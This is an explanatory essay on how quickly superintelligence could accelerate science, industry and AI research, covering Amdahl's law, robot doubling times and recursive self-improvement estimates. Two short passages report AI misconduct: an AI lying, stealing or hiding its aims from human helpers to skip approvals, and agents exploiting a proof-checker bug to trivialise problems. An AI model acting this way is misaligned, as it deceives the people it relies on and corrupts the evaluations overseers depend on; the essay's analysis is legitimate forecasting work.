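A superintelligence running such a laboratory would think much faster than GPT-5, but it would still have to wait 20 hours for the wells. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast thinking would make a project only 1/w times as fast, where w is the fraction of the project's original time spent on physical waiting.

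Suppose that 80% of a ten-year project is spent waiting for physical processes. A superintelligence that did all the thinking instantly would save the other two years, so the project would finish in eight years, 1.25 times as fast. If only 20% were waiting, the project would finish in two years, five times as fast. The same superintelligence could therefore speed up some fields much more than others.

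This calculation assumes the machine runs the same experiments people would. A better thinker could choose more informative experiments, skip those whose results it can predict, or invent a quicker way to measure the same thing. If only a fraction r of the original waiting time remains, the project goes 1/(w × r) times as fast.

Take a 100-day project with 20 days of thinking and 20 experiments, done one after another, that last four days each:

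| What the machine changes | Days left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| It thinks instantly | 80 | 1.25 times |
| It also needs only ten experiments | 40 | 2.5 times |
| It also needs only five experiments | 20 | 5 times |
| It needs five, and a new method cuts each to one day | 5 | 20 times |

Running experiments side by side also saves time. If the machine needed all 20 experiments but could run them in five batches of four, they would take 20 days. It would need four sets of equipment, and it couldn't use one result to design another experiment in the same batch.

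GPT-5's project shows how much time this can save. At 20 hours each, testing almost 30,000 mixtures one at a time would have taken about 67 years. If all the mixtures in each round had incubated together, the six rounds would have taken only 120 hours, or five days. The project took six months, so the reactions account for very little of that time. Smith and colleagues don't give a breakdown of the rest, but it included preparing materials, obtaining new chemicals, improving the process and sometimes waiting for busy machines. A superintelligence might organise all of that much better, but it would still have to wait for supplies to be delivered.

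New methods can also shorten each experiment. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes an AI-guided system called PoLARIS that carried out 120 experiments in 12 hours to make certain nanomaterials brighter. It ran the reactions in small flowing droplets and used each round's results to choose the next recipe. Some experiments can't go that fast, such as a study of whether a drug slows ageing, which has to follow people as they age.

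For now, ideas are being generated faster than laboratories can test them. A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, involving 16 amino acids, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*. The researchers tested only hypotheses involving five of those amino acids in the laboratory. A better way of picking promising hypotheses might have helped them more than generating additional ones.

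### How many experiments could better thinking save?

Amodei guesses that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, a tenfold speed-up. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field, and that the same few people often make several of these discoveries. If progress depended mainly on long experiments or luck, he would expect the discoveries to be spread across more people.

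He also thinks scientists could have made many of these discoveries years earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for people to realise they could use it to edit genes. This is a reasonable argument for high returns to intelligence, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is, because we now know which of thousands of bacterial oddities turned out to matter. Some of the 25 years may also have gone into experiments that even a superintelligence would have needed.

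Amodei is very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, which is at least as fast on average. He reasons that experiments and new equipment involve a delay that nobody can remove, but a million copies of the AI could work on separate problems at the same time. The first results would therefore take a while, but many could arrive together.

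The AI researcher François Chollet is more pessimistic about how far thinking itself can improve. In remarks quoted by Noahpinion, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly spherical. If he is right, and the best human teams are already close to the limit, a superintelligence would need almost as many experiments as they do, and the first row of the table would be close to correct.

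Chollet accepts that individual people aren't at the limit yet. AlphaFold is some evidence that whole fields aren't either, since it outperformed decades of careful physical modelling. But it learned from structures that biologists had already worked out by experiment. This made many future experiments unnecessary, but the approach only works where there are past experiments to learn from.

### Limits that thinking can't remove

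Sometimes the necessary data is missing. Amodei points out that particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A superintelligence might design a better accelerator, but someone would still have to build it before anyone could learn which theory was right.

Chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another, are unpredictable even with good data because small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting point 1,000 times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Even a machine that measured and calculated vastly better could therefore forecast only slightly further ahead.

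Physical laws set even stricter limits, because even a superintelligence couldn't send a signal faster than light. Genewein and colleagues also caution that an ASI wouldn't be omnipotent, and that it is uncertain whether it could cure ageing or reshape matter with tiny robots.

Laws and other people's consent also limit a superintelligence, but less rigidly. Even a drug it designed would need volunteers and a regulator's approval. But it can shorten this process by designing drugs that work better. Clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs work only a little, and small benefits are hard to distinguish from chance. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would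 have been possible.

Amodei describes an AI that respects these constraints. An AI willing to lie, steal or break the law could skip the approvals, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear. It would still have to wait for cells to grow, and it would have to keep its helpers from learning what they were helping with, or from caring about it.

People have some control over a superintelligence that depends on human workers, because they can stop working for it. Noah Smith suggests in Noahpinion that people who don't want AI to take over should consider denying it at least one thing he thinks it still needs, such as capable robots. People would lose some of their control if the superintelligence used human workers to build a robot workforce that could replace them. Their control also depends on knowing whom they work for. A technician with a normal contract and salary from what looks like an ordinary company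 has no particular reason to refuse the work.

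## How fast could robots and factories multiply?

A superintelligence that depended on human workers could have them build robots, which could then build more robots. This could lead to an industrial explosion, a rapid, accelerating rise in physical production as automated factories and robots build more of themselves. The speed of that explosion affects how long a cognitive superintelligence would have to wait for large-scale physical power.

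Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages: AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally very small machines replace the robots. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and accept that people might choose not to go through all the stages. In the note's online discussion, Davidson explained that it assumes plenty of AI labour at the level of top humans, but nothing stronger. A superintelligence might therefore multiply robots and factories faster than estimated below.

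### Why factories would lag behind software

Forethought expects an industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI. One reason is that data on physical work is scarce. Another is that the tasks in AI research are less varied than those in the physical economy.

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical growth to be slower as well. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. They guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double. Robots are also much harder to copy than software. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful model almost as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to manufacture millions of humanoids, even with a perfect design. The delay would be shorter if the world already had many machines that lacked only good software, since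 an update could put them all to work at once.

### AI managers and human hands

The first stage needs no robots. Workers could carry phones with cameras and microphones while an AI watched them work and advised each of them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a one-time, roughly tenfold gain in physical output. They multiply gains of about twofold from more productive workers, about threefold from better-run firms and about twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs, then round the resulting 12 down to 10.

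Their figure for workers comes partly from a study of mostly manual jobs, in which people one standard deviation above the mean produced about 1.2 times the average. If productivity follows a bell curve, someone three standard deviations above the mean would produce 1.6 times the average. The researcher David Manheim objected that productivity may have a fat tail, with a few people many times better than the rest, so the potential gain could be much larger. Benjamin Todd replied that the studies he had seen mostly found a bell curve, except in elite knowledge work. Even if Manheim is right, an AI's instructions may not pass on what makes the best workers good. For example, a novice plumber told which joint to use would still lack the skill that comes from 20 years of practice.

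The threefold gain from better-run firms looks high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, compares factories in the same industry. A factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average factory. Binder attributes only about a third of the spread to things AI could probably fix, such as poor management. Closing a third of the 50% gap would raise the average factory's output by about 17%.

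The gain from office workers is doubtful too. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, and doubling the workforce without adding machines wouldn't double output. A total gain of two or three times seems more plausible than a gain of ten times.

### A robot that repays its price in six weeks

The next stage begins when robots can do all the physical work, including making more robots. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

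Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, illustrates why investors would want to pay for this. Suppose a $30,000 robot replaces labour that costs $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it does $720 worth of work a day, so it repays its price in just under six weeks.

This assumes that the robot works as fast as a person, never stops and costs nothing to run. At half a person's speed, and with a quarter of its time lost to charging and repairs, payback would take 16 weeks. The price is also a guess at what a mass-produced robot would cost. Binder's series puts current humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, though Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a price of $100,000 and still gets a payback time of under six months.

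The calculation also values every hour of robot work at $30, however many robots there are. If robots became so common that an hour sold for $3, payback would take more than a year. Binder thinks demand would stay strong for some time, because giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But a tenfold increase is only a little over three doublings. Growth beyond that would depend on new wants, such as the custom-built mansions he mentions, or on governments building for military reasons.

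Even a correct payback time isn't enough to work out how quickly the number of robots could double. A company can buy one robot from an existing factory, but supplying millions requires building new factories.

### Forethought's one-year doubling

Forethought tries to account for the factories in two ways. One compares the value factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of their buildings and equipment. If all of that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less.

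The other estimate starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and the robot is assumed to do six times as much work because it runs day and night at twice the average pace. That work would be worth $240,000 a year, so the robot would earn back its price in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years, because building new factories costs more than renting space in old ones, and building them quickly costs even more. They then halve the result, assuming AI would replace the paid human thinking that might make up half of a robot's cost.

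The two results agree, but this is weak support because both depend on assuming large productivity gains from AI management. The note is also not entirely consistent, since its main text suggests a doubling time of about a year while its appendix ends with "a few years". For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years.

Davidson also conceded in the discussion that the estimate assumes people reinvest everything they produce. They now reinvest about 20% and consume the rest, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long.

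### What every industry needs from every other

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains why automation could change growth so much. Investors can buy more machines, but they can't quickly increase the number of workers. If machines replace workers, investment can increase all the main inputs to production.

Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast such an economy could grow. The tables show, for example, how much electricity goes into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945, he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

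*The AI Industrial Explosion* starts with 2017 US tables covering about 400 industries and adds data on the buildings and machines each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Binder replaces human workers with robots and computers but otherwise keeps 2017 production methods. He then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown how to find this maximum.

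Suppose a one-industry economy needs $1.50 of buildings and machines to produce $1 of goods a year, and uses up 30 cents of that dollar on materials and repairs. If it invests the other 70 cents, its capital grows by 0.70/1.50, or about 47% a year. With continuous reinvestment, it doubles in about a year and a half. If people consumed half of the 70 cents, doubling would take about three years.

The next table gives doubling times based on the growth rates in Binder's series. Each row adds a complication to the rows above it.

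| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Delays in building and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output for consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

If both robots and the computing they need cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row rises only from 1.2 to 2.1 years with plants running as they do today. Consumption has a larger effect than anything else in the table, and it depends on choices that can't be predicted from production figures. Binder thinks competition would push people to reinvest more. If two equal countries could each grow at 80% a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the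 output after two years.

### Minerals, fuel and waiting

Rapid growth would force mining companies to use poorer ores. Binder finds that this hardly matters for most metals, because mining is only about 1% of output. Copper mining might need two or three times as much equipment per tonne, but the economy would grow almost as fast as it would otherwise.

Rare metals could be a bigger problem. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Manufacturers would use less of these metals as prices rose, but gold is fairly important in electronics.

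Building enough capital for a fourfold expansion would use up most oil reserves, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. With solar panels and batteries at projected 2030 prices, and plants running day and night, the economy in Binder's model takes about 18 months to double, even without construction delays or consumption. The table allows for costlier mining and fuel but gives a doubling time of 12 months at the same stage, which may be too short.

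Construction delays matter more when growth is fast, because materials in an unfinished factory produce nothing while the rest of the economy doubles. The table is based on the assumption that buildings take an average of six months to become useful and equipment takes one month. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If the average wait for buildings were two years, the doubling time with plants running day and night would be about 17 months, before allowing for consumption or more difficult mining.

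In the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, a co-author argued that industry has found new sources or substitutes when materials became scarce in the past. That is a good reason to doubt that minerals would stop growth altogether, but industry has usually had decades to adjust. A commenter replied that new mines open slowly, typically taking over a decade to get from exploration to a feasibility study, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. An economy that doubled every year would double about 14 times before a newly explored deposit produced anything, so early growth would have to rely on known deposits unless AI made exploration far quicker.

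### The slow first doubling

A stock of robots that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years, but the starting stock may be small. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by 2025, so a thousandfold increase would give at most about 100 million, or one for every 80 people.

The calculation also leaves out the time the whole economy would need to reorganise production. Machinery is about 1% of US output now, but about 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest way to make that shift without reducing anyone's living standards, using energy production as a rough measure of the economy's size. With plants running as they do today, energy production doubles in 4.3 years, doubles again 1.9 years later, and then approaches the maximum rate of growth. If it continued at that rate, it would grow roughly 27-fold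 by the tenth year, rather than a thousandfold. With plants running day and night, it would grow about 300-fold.

Neither figure includes construction delays or rising consumption. With realistic allowances for both, Binder expects the first doubling to take four to five years even if plants run day and night. His model also assumes that a single planner makes every investment and knows what the economy will need. Real investors would make mistakes, and many would wait to see whether the robots worked.

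All these estimates start from full automation, which nobody has observed in an economy. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) therefore models human-run robot manufacturing separately from robots that build robots. It calibrates human-run manufacturing to scenarios for 2025 to 2050, but treats robots building robots as hypothetical.

### Would an AGI know what to build?

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because such jobs require real-time control, spatial reasoning and continual learning. He thinks the hardware is less of an obstacle. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

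Binder also breaks down the work in a fast-growing industrial economy. More than half of the tasks would be unnecessary or need no body. Another 14% involve operating machines or reading instruments, and about a third need movement and manual dexterity. He guesses that today's engineers couldn't automate a few percent of the tasks even with AGI, especially routing floppy cables and working by touch out of sight, as with the nut behind the kitchen cabinet. New factories could avoid some of this work by using parts designed for machines to connect.

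This is a reasonable case for factories, but it depends on a demanding definition of AGI. A system could beat everyone at mathematics and still be poor at real-time control, so it might be unable to operate the robots it designed. Binder judges that machines could do construction work because it generally involves large pieces and coarse movements, but he hasn't assessed the work task by task.

Binder says that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of people. This estimate assumes that accountants and shop assistants could learn the remaining jobs and would want to do them.

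Economists disagree about how much the remaining tasks would slow growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Jones and Tonetti in which tasks that are slow to improve, which Jones calls "weak links", hold back growth even though AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough.

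*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) sets out when human labour would remain permanently necessary. If computing power grows without limit, one essential physical task that cannot be automated at any cost is enough. If computing power has a ceiling, an essential physical task that is very costly to automate can be enough. A task that is merely difficult to automate may therefore delay an industrial explosion for years without preventing it.

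### From years to days

Growth could be faster with better production methods. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers only methods that industry has already used, and estimates doubling times of four to eight months. Some of the gain comes from older methods. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel, which is worthwhile if robot labour is cheap. Factories could also do without offices and use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Binder is confident about removing the offices but much less sure how much cheaper engineers could make the equipment.

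Forethought also accounts for learning through experience. Costs in many industries halve after production has doubled between one and five times, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that the growth rate of robots doubles each time their cost halves. Suppose the cost halves after every three doublings. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each, which makes nine doublings in five and a quarter years. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, which is impossible, so something would have to slow the growth.

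Energy would eventually limit growth. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10^14 robots, or more than 10,000 per person, if each used 100 watts, about as much as a human body. Extending the learning curves that far gives a doubling time of anywhere from a few days to less than a second. The last figure is absurd, and the wide range shows that the curves are of little use for predicting such a distant future.

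Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate for the final stage, nanotechnology, on biology, because small things are generally quicker to build. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. The note calls days or weeks an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply. A reader objected that evolution may not have produced the fastest possible design, just as a cheetah's speed doesn't limit a robot's. Davidson agreed that the estimate wasn't a true upper bound. He added that it could also be too fast, since flies may be too limited to rebuild a whole economy.

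*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives even faster examples. Plants in the duckweed family can double their mass in under 48 hours, and one species of bacteria doubles in less than ten minutes, though neither can make a machine tool. Engineers can also make large short-term sacrifices to build infrastructure for faster growth later, which evolution can't do.

The energy needed to build power plants may be a more useful guide. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* defines a power source's energy payback time as how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produced 10 a day would have a payback time of ten days. Today's panels take about a year, so an economy that ran entirely on them could double no faster than about every eight months.

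Binder sketches a much lighter solar power system that would last one year. It would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission. After adding the factories and supply delays, he estimates that energy production could double every ten days to a month. The design relies on a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains than solar panels, so they could still keep the whole economy from growing that fast.

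### Could governments prevent it?

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not stop it. If one country banned the robots, another could build them and become far richer, so an agreement between the United States and China would have to include every other country too. A simple model in *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that the explosion could start with little investment. Total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of GDP into a fully automated sector each year, and in about 12 years if they put in only 0.1%.

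Even with enough money, the builders would depend in the early years on the few firms that make advanced chips and machine tools, and governments could restrict those firms' sales. Permit delays could also greatly change the fastest estimates, because the third part of Binder's series assumes that AGI eliminates regulatory delays.

The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables show what a fully automated economy could produce, but not whether AI will master the remaining physical tasks or how much people would let it build.

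## Could AI progress stop before superintelligence?

AI progress could stall before it produces a superintelligence, which would have to do nearly everything far better than people. It could even stall before AI can do almost every human job, which an industrial explosion requires. Nothing about computers suggests that progress would stall at human level in particular. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems that improve AI would keep speeding up progress or would soon run out of easy improvements.

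### Advantages that brains don't have

Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve. Better hardware lets a program think faster and work with more information at once, and the program can move to a better computer whenever one becomes available.

Copies of a program can also pool what they learn. If 1,000 copies of a model each practise a different task, developers can average the changes from training and apply the result to every copy. People have to teach each other through speech and writing, which lose much of what the teacher knows.

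Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate the size of the workforce that copying AI systems could create. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they say this could be about ten times too high or too low. The leading companies employ only thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for research, leaving none for customers.

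Digital minds may also have disadvantages. Genewein and colleagues describe Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep concepts partly because they can communicate so little information at a time. A machine that can exchange vast amounts of raw data may never need to form such concepts. Training on human writing seems to give models some human concepts anyway, though perhaps not the ability to form new ones.

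Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AIs count. This qualification matters because copying an AI adds researchers without making any of them smarter. Chan and colleagues point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

### Tenfold growth in effective compute

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computing power, a company's effective compute doubles even if it buys no new chips.

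Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same computing. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten.

Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, but spending can't keep growing so fast. If it grew 2.5 times a year, $100 billion would become about $950 trillion after a decade, several times the world's current annual output. Even without higher spending, the cost of a given AI task would fall at least fourfold a year if chips and algorithms kept improving at the same rate. A task that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $15,000 in eight years.

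Today's AI abilities could therefore become very cheap to use even if the best systems stopped improving. New abilities are harder to predict, because nobody knows how much ability the extra compute will add. If each further step takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth in that compute produces one step a year, and progress slows when the growth slows.

### Four routes from AGI to ASI

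Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to superintelligence, which could all operate at once. Companies could keep scaling up models, data and compute. Researchers could discover a new paradigm, such as a very different architecture or training method. Large groups of AGIs could achieve what no single AGI could. And AI could speed up the research that improves AI, which is called recursive self-improvement.

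Scaling is the only route to superintelligence with a long enough record to extrapolate from, and new paradigms are almost impossible to forecast. Running many systems together matters most if individual systems get stuck at human level, because companies could still use millions of them on problems that can be split into parts.

Weak forms of self-improvement already exist. AI helps write research code, design chips and produce data used to train later models. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from its own games, though its basic design stayed the same. AIs could also specialise, as people do, and use the time they save to support more specialists.

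### The self-improvement loop

Self-improvement could be fastest in software. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. In the simplest model, therefore, the hardware is fixed and AI does all the research.

Whether progress then speeds up depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work the same chips can do. If r is 2, doubling the total research effort makes the software four times as efficient.

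Improvements get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that each doubling also lets the same chips do twice as much research in the same time. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

The table starts with a first doubling that takes 12 months.

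| r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2 years 10 months |

With r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit into 41 months. That can't happen, so r would have to fall eventually. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the work.

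### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that both have tripled each year, which makes r exactly 1, the dividing line between progress speeding up and fading. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on the efficiency of running models rather than training them. Its growth rates of 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for research effort give an r of about 1.07.

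Other estimates are higher. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses a figure of about 1.25 from earlier research on software such as chess programs. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which gives central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90% ranges for two of the three extend below 1.

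Chan and colleagues use the average of the three to calculate how fast AI would progress if nothing else held it back. The first doubling would take 4.5 months, and each later one would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The simple formula gives 82% for the same r. The results differ because the averaged estimates imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. This is doubtful, and Chan and colleagues themselves warn that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace, the same r would give a tenfold acceleration after about 23 months.

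All these numbers rest on weak data. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Given those estimates, if research effort triples each year, r could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the authors of published papers, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped.

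A bigger problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period researchers studied. Some of the progress they credit to better software may have depended on having more chips, in which case r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them could raise r.

The estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) both draw heavily on one earlier set of figures, so their agreement adds little evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that returns to software research may be high enough for accelerating growth, but calls the evidence inconclusive. It also warns that assuming research input grows in step with software efficiency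 makes the forecasts too optimistic.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks predictions of an intelligence explosion rely on implausible assumptions about growth, partly because good ideas get harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, a strong assumption. The tenfold acceleration above needs r to stay high while software efficiency doubles about eight and a half times, a roughly 360-fold gain. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, but they don't know when. A burst that ended after nine doublings could still change AI enormously.

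### Can software keep improving without more chips?

AI systems that do research would need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. If millions of these systems shared a fixed number of chips, they might spend most of their time waiting for results.

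Economists describe this kind of shortage with a formula in which a parameter, ρ, sets how easily one input can replace another. When ρ is negative, a fixed supply of one input caps output, however much of the other is added. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates that with ρ = −0.2, unlimited AI labour would make software progress only about 30 times as fast, which would still fit a year's progress into about 12 days.

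The cap is extremely sensitive to ρ. If labour and computing have equal weight in the formula, the cap is 2^(−1/ρ), or 1,024 when ρ is −0.1, 32 when it is −0.2 and 4 when it is −0.5. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. A commenter under the post argued that the ratio of researchers to computing has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple version of the formula, but less so if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs.

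Some evidence suggests that finding better algorithms requires large experiments. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how limited computing could stall progress with an extreme model in which better algorithms help only until they exceed the available computing. In this model, a company with 100 units of computing doubles its capabilities by raising its algorithms from 50 to 100, but gains nothing by raising them from 100 to 1,000.

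The past may be a poor guide, however, because companies have expected to have more chips every year and so have had little reason to look for algorithms that work well with a fixed number. AI researchers might find such algorithms once they had to, or learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. Better software would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

Uneven progress could also end a burst early. If a training process has two parts that each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55. No further improvement to that part could bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts "growth spurts", and expect AI to help most where it can check results easily.

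### Data, concepts and tests

Models may run short of good training data. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly replaced internet data by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. AI research suits this method fairly well because agents can test a change and measure the result, but other fields depend on slower and noisier feedback from the real world.

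Research also tends to get harder. Keeping computer chips improving at the traditional rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI could supply such an increase quickly. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. Some of that growth comes from higher spending, so the same increase would take longer without spending more money. The extra researchers would also still need experiments.

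Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suggests that AI trained on human writing may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts, a limit Genewein and colleagues call the "abstraction barrier". They doubt that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could work out general relativity, however much text it had. People at the time couldn't have done it either without centuries of new mathematics and measurements, which makes the example less decisive. But it does suggest that a machine would have to observe the world and test its concepts there, which would tie its progress to the speed of physical experiments.

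Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models are not a route to human-level intelligence at all. Genewein and colleagues partly agree. They report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach needs additions such as continual learning and more robust decision-making, but they think developers may be able to add these step by step. LeCun objects to a particular method. If he is right, superintelligence would have to wait for a new paradigm, which could take a long time or come suddenly.

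Tim Dettmers, who researches ways to run AI on less hardware, argues that computing is a physical process and that steady gains in AI now take exponentially growing resources. Genewein and colleagues also worry that large systems may spend most of their time moving data between chips and memory. These limits are a strong reason to doubt that scaling can continue indefinitely, but a weaker objection to self-improvement through software, provided the new software doesn't depend on more hardware.

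Evaluation may be the hardest bottleneck to get around. A model can't learn from its attempts unless something scores them correctly, and people may be unable to judge superhuman work. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it rewrite a hard problem as a trivial one, and some of the others copied the trick. A new model trained on those scores might have become better at exploiting the checker without improving at mathematics.

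People could also stop AI progress on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But Genewein and colleagues think competition between companies and countries might override attempts to slow down.

### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic says AI wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, so they need outside confirmation.

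Even accurate figures for AI's share of research work don't show how much faster research has become. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the work instantly, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, but if it did 90% instantly, research would be ten times as fast. Automating the last few tasks that people still do could therefore speed up research more than automating the first few did.

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether the loop can already sustain itself. They use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, raising a model's score by one point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. If r is 1, getting that 15% from better algorithms takes roughly 15% more research effort. Each one-point gain must therefore increase research effort by at least 15%, or the next point will take longer to reach.

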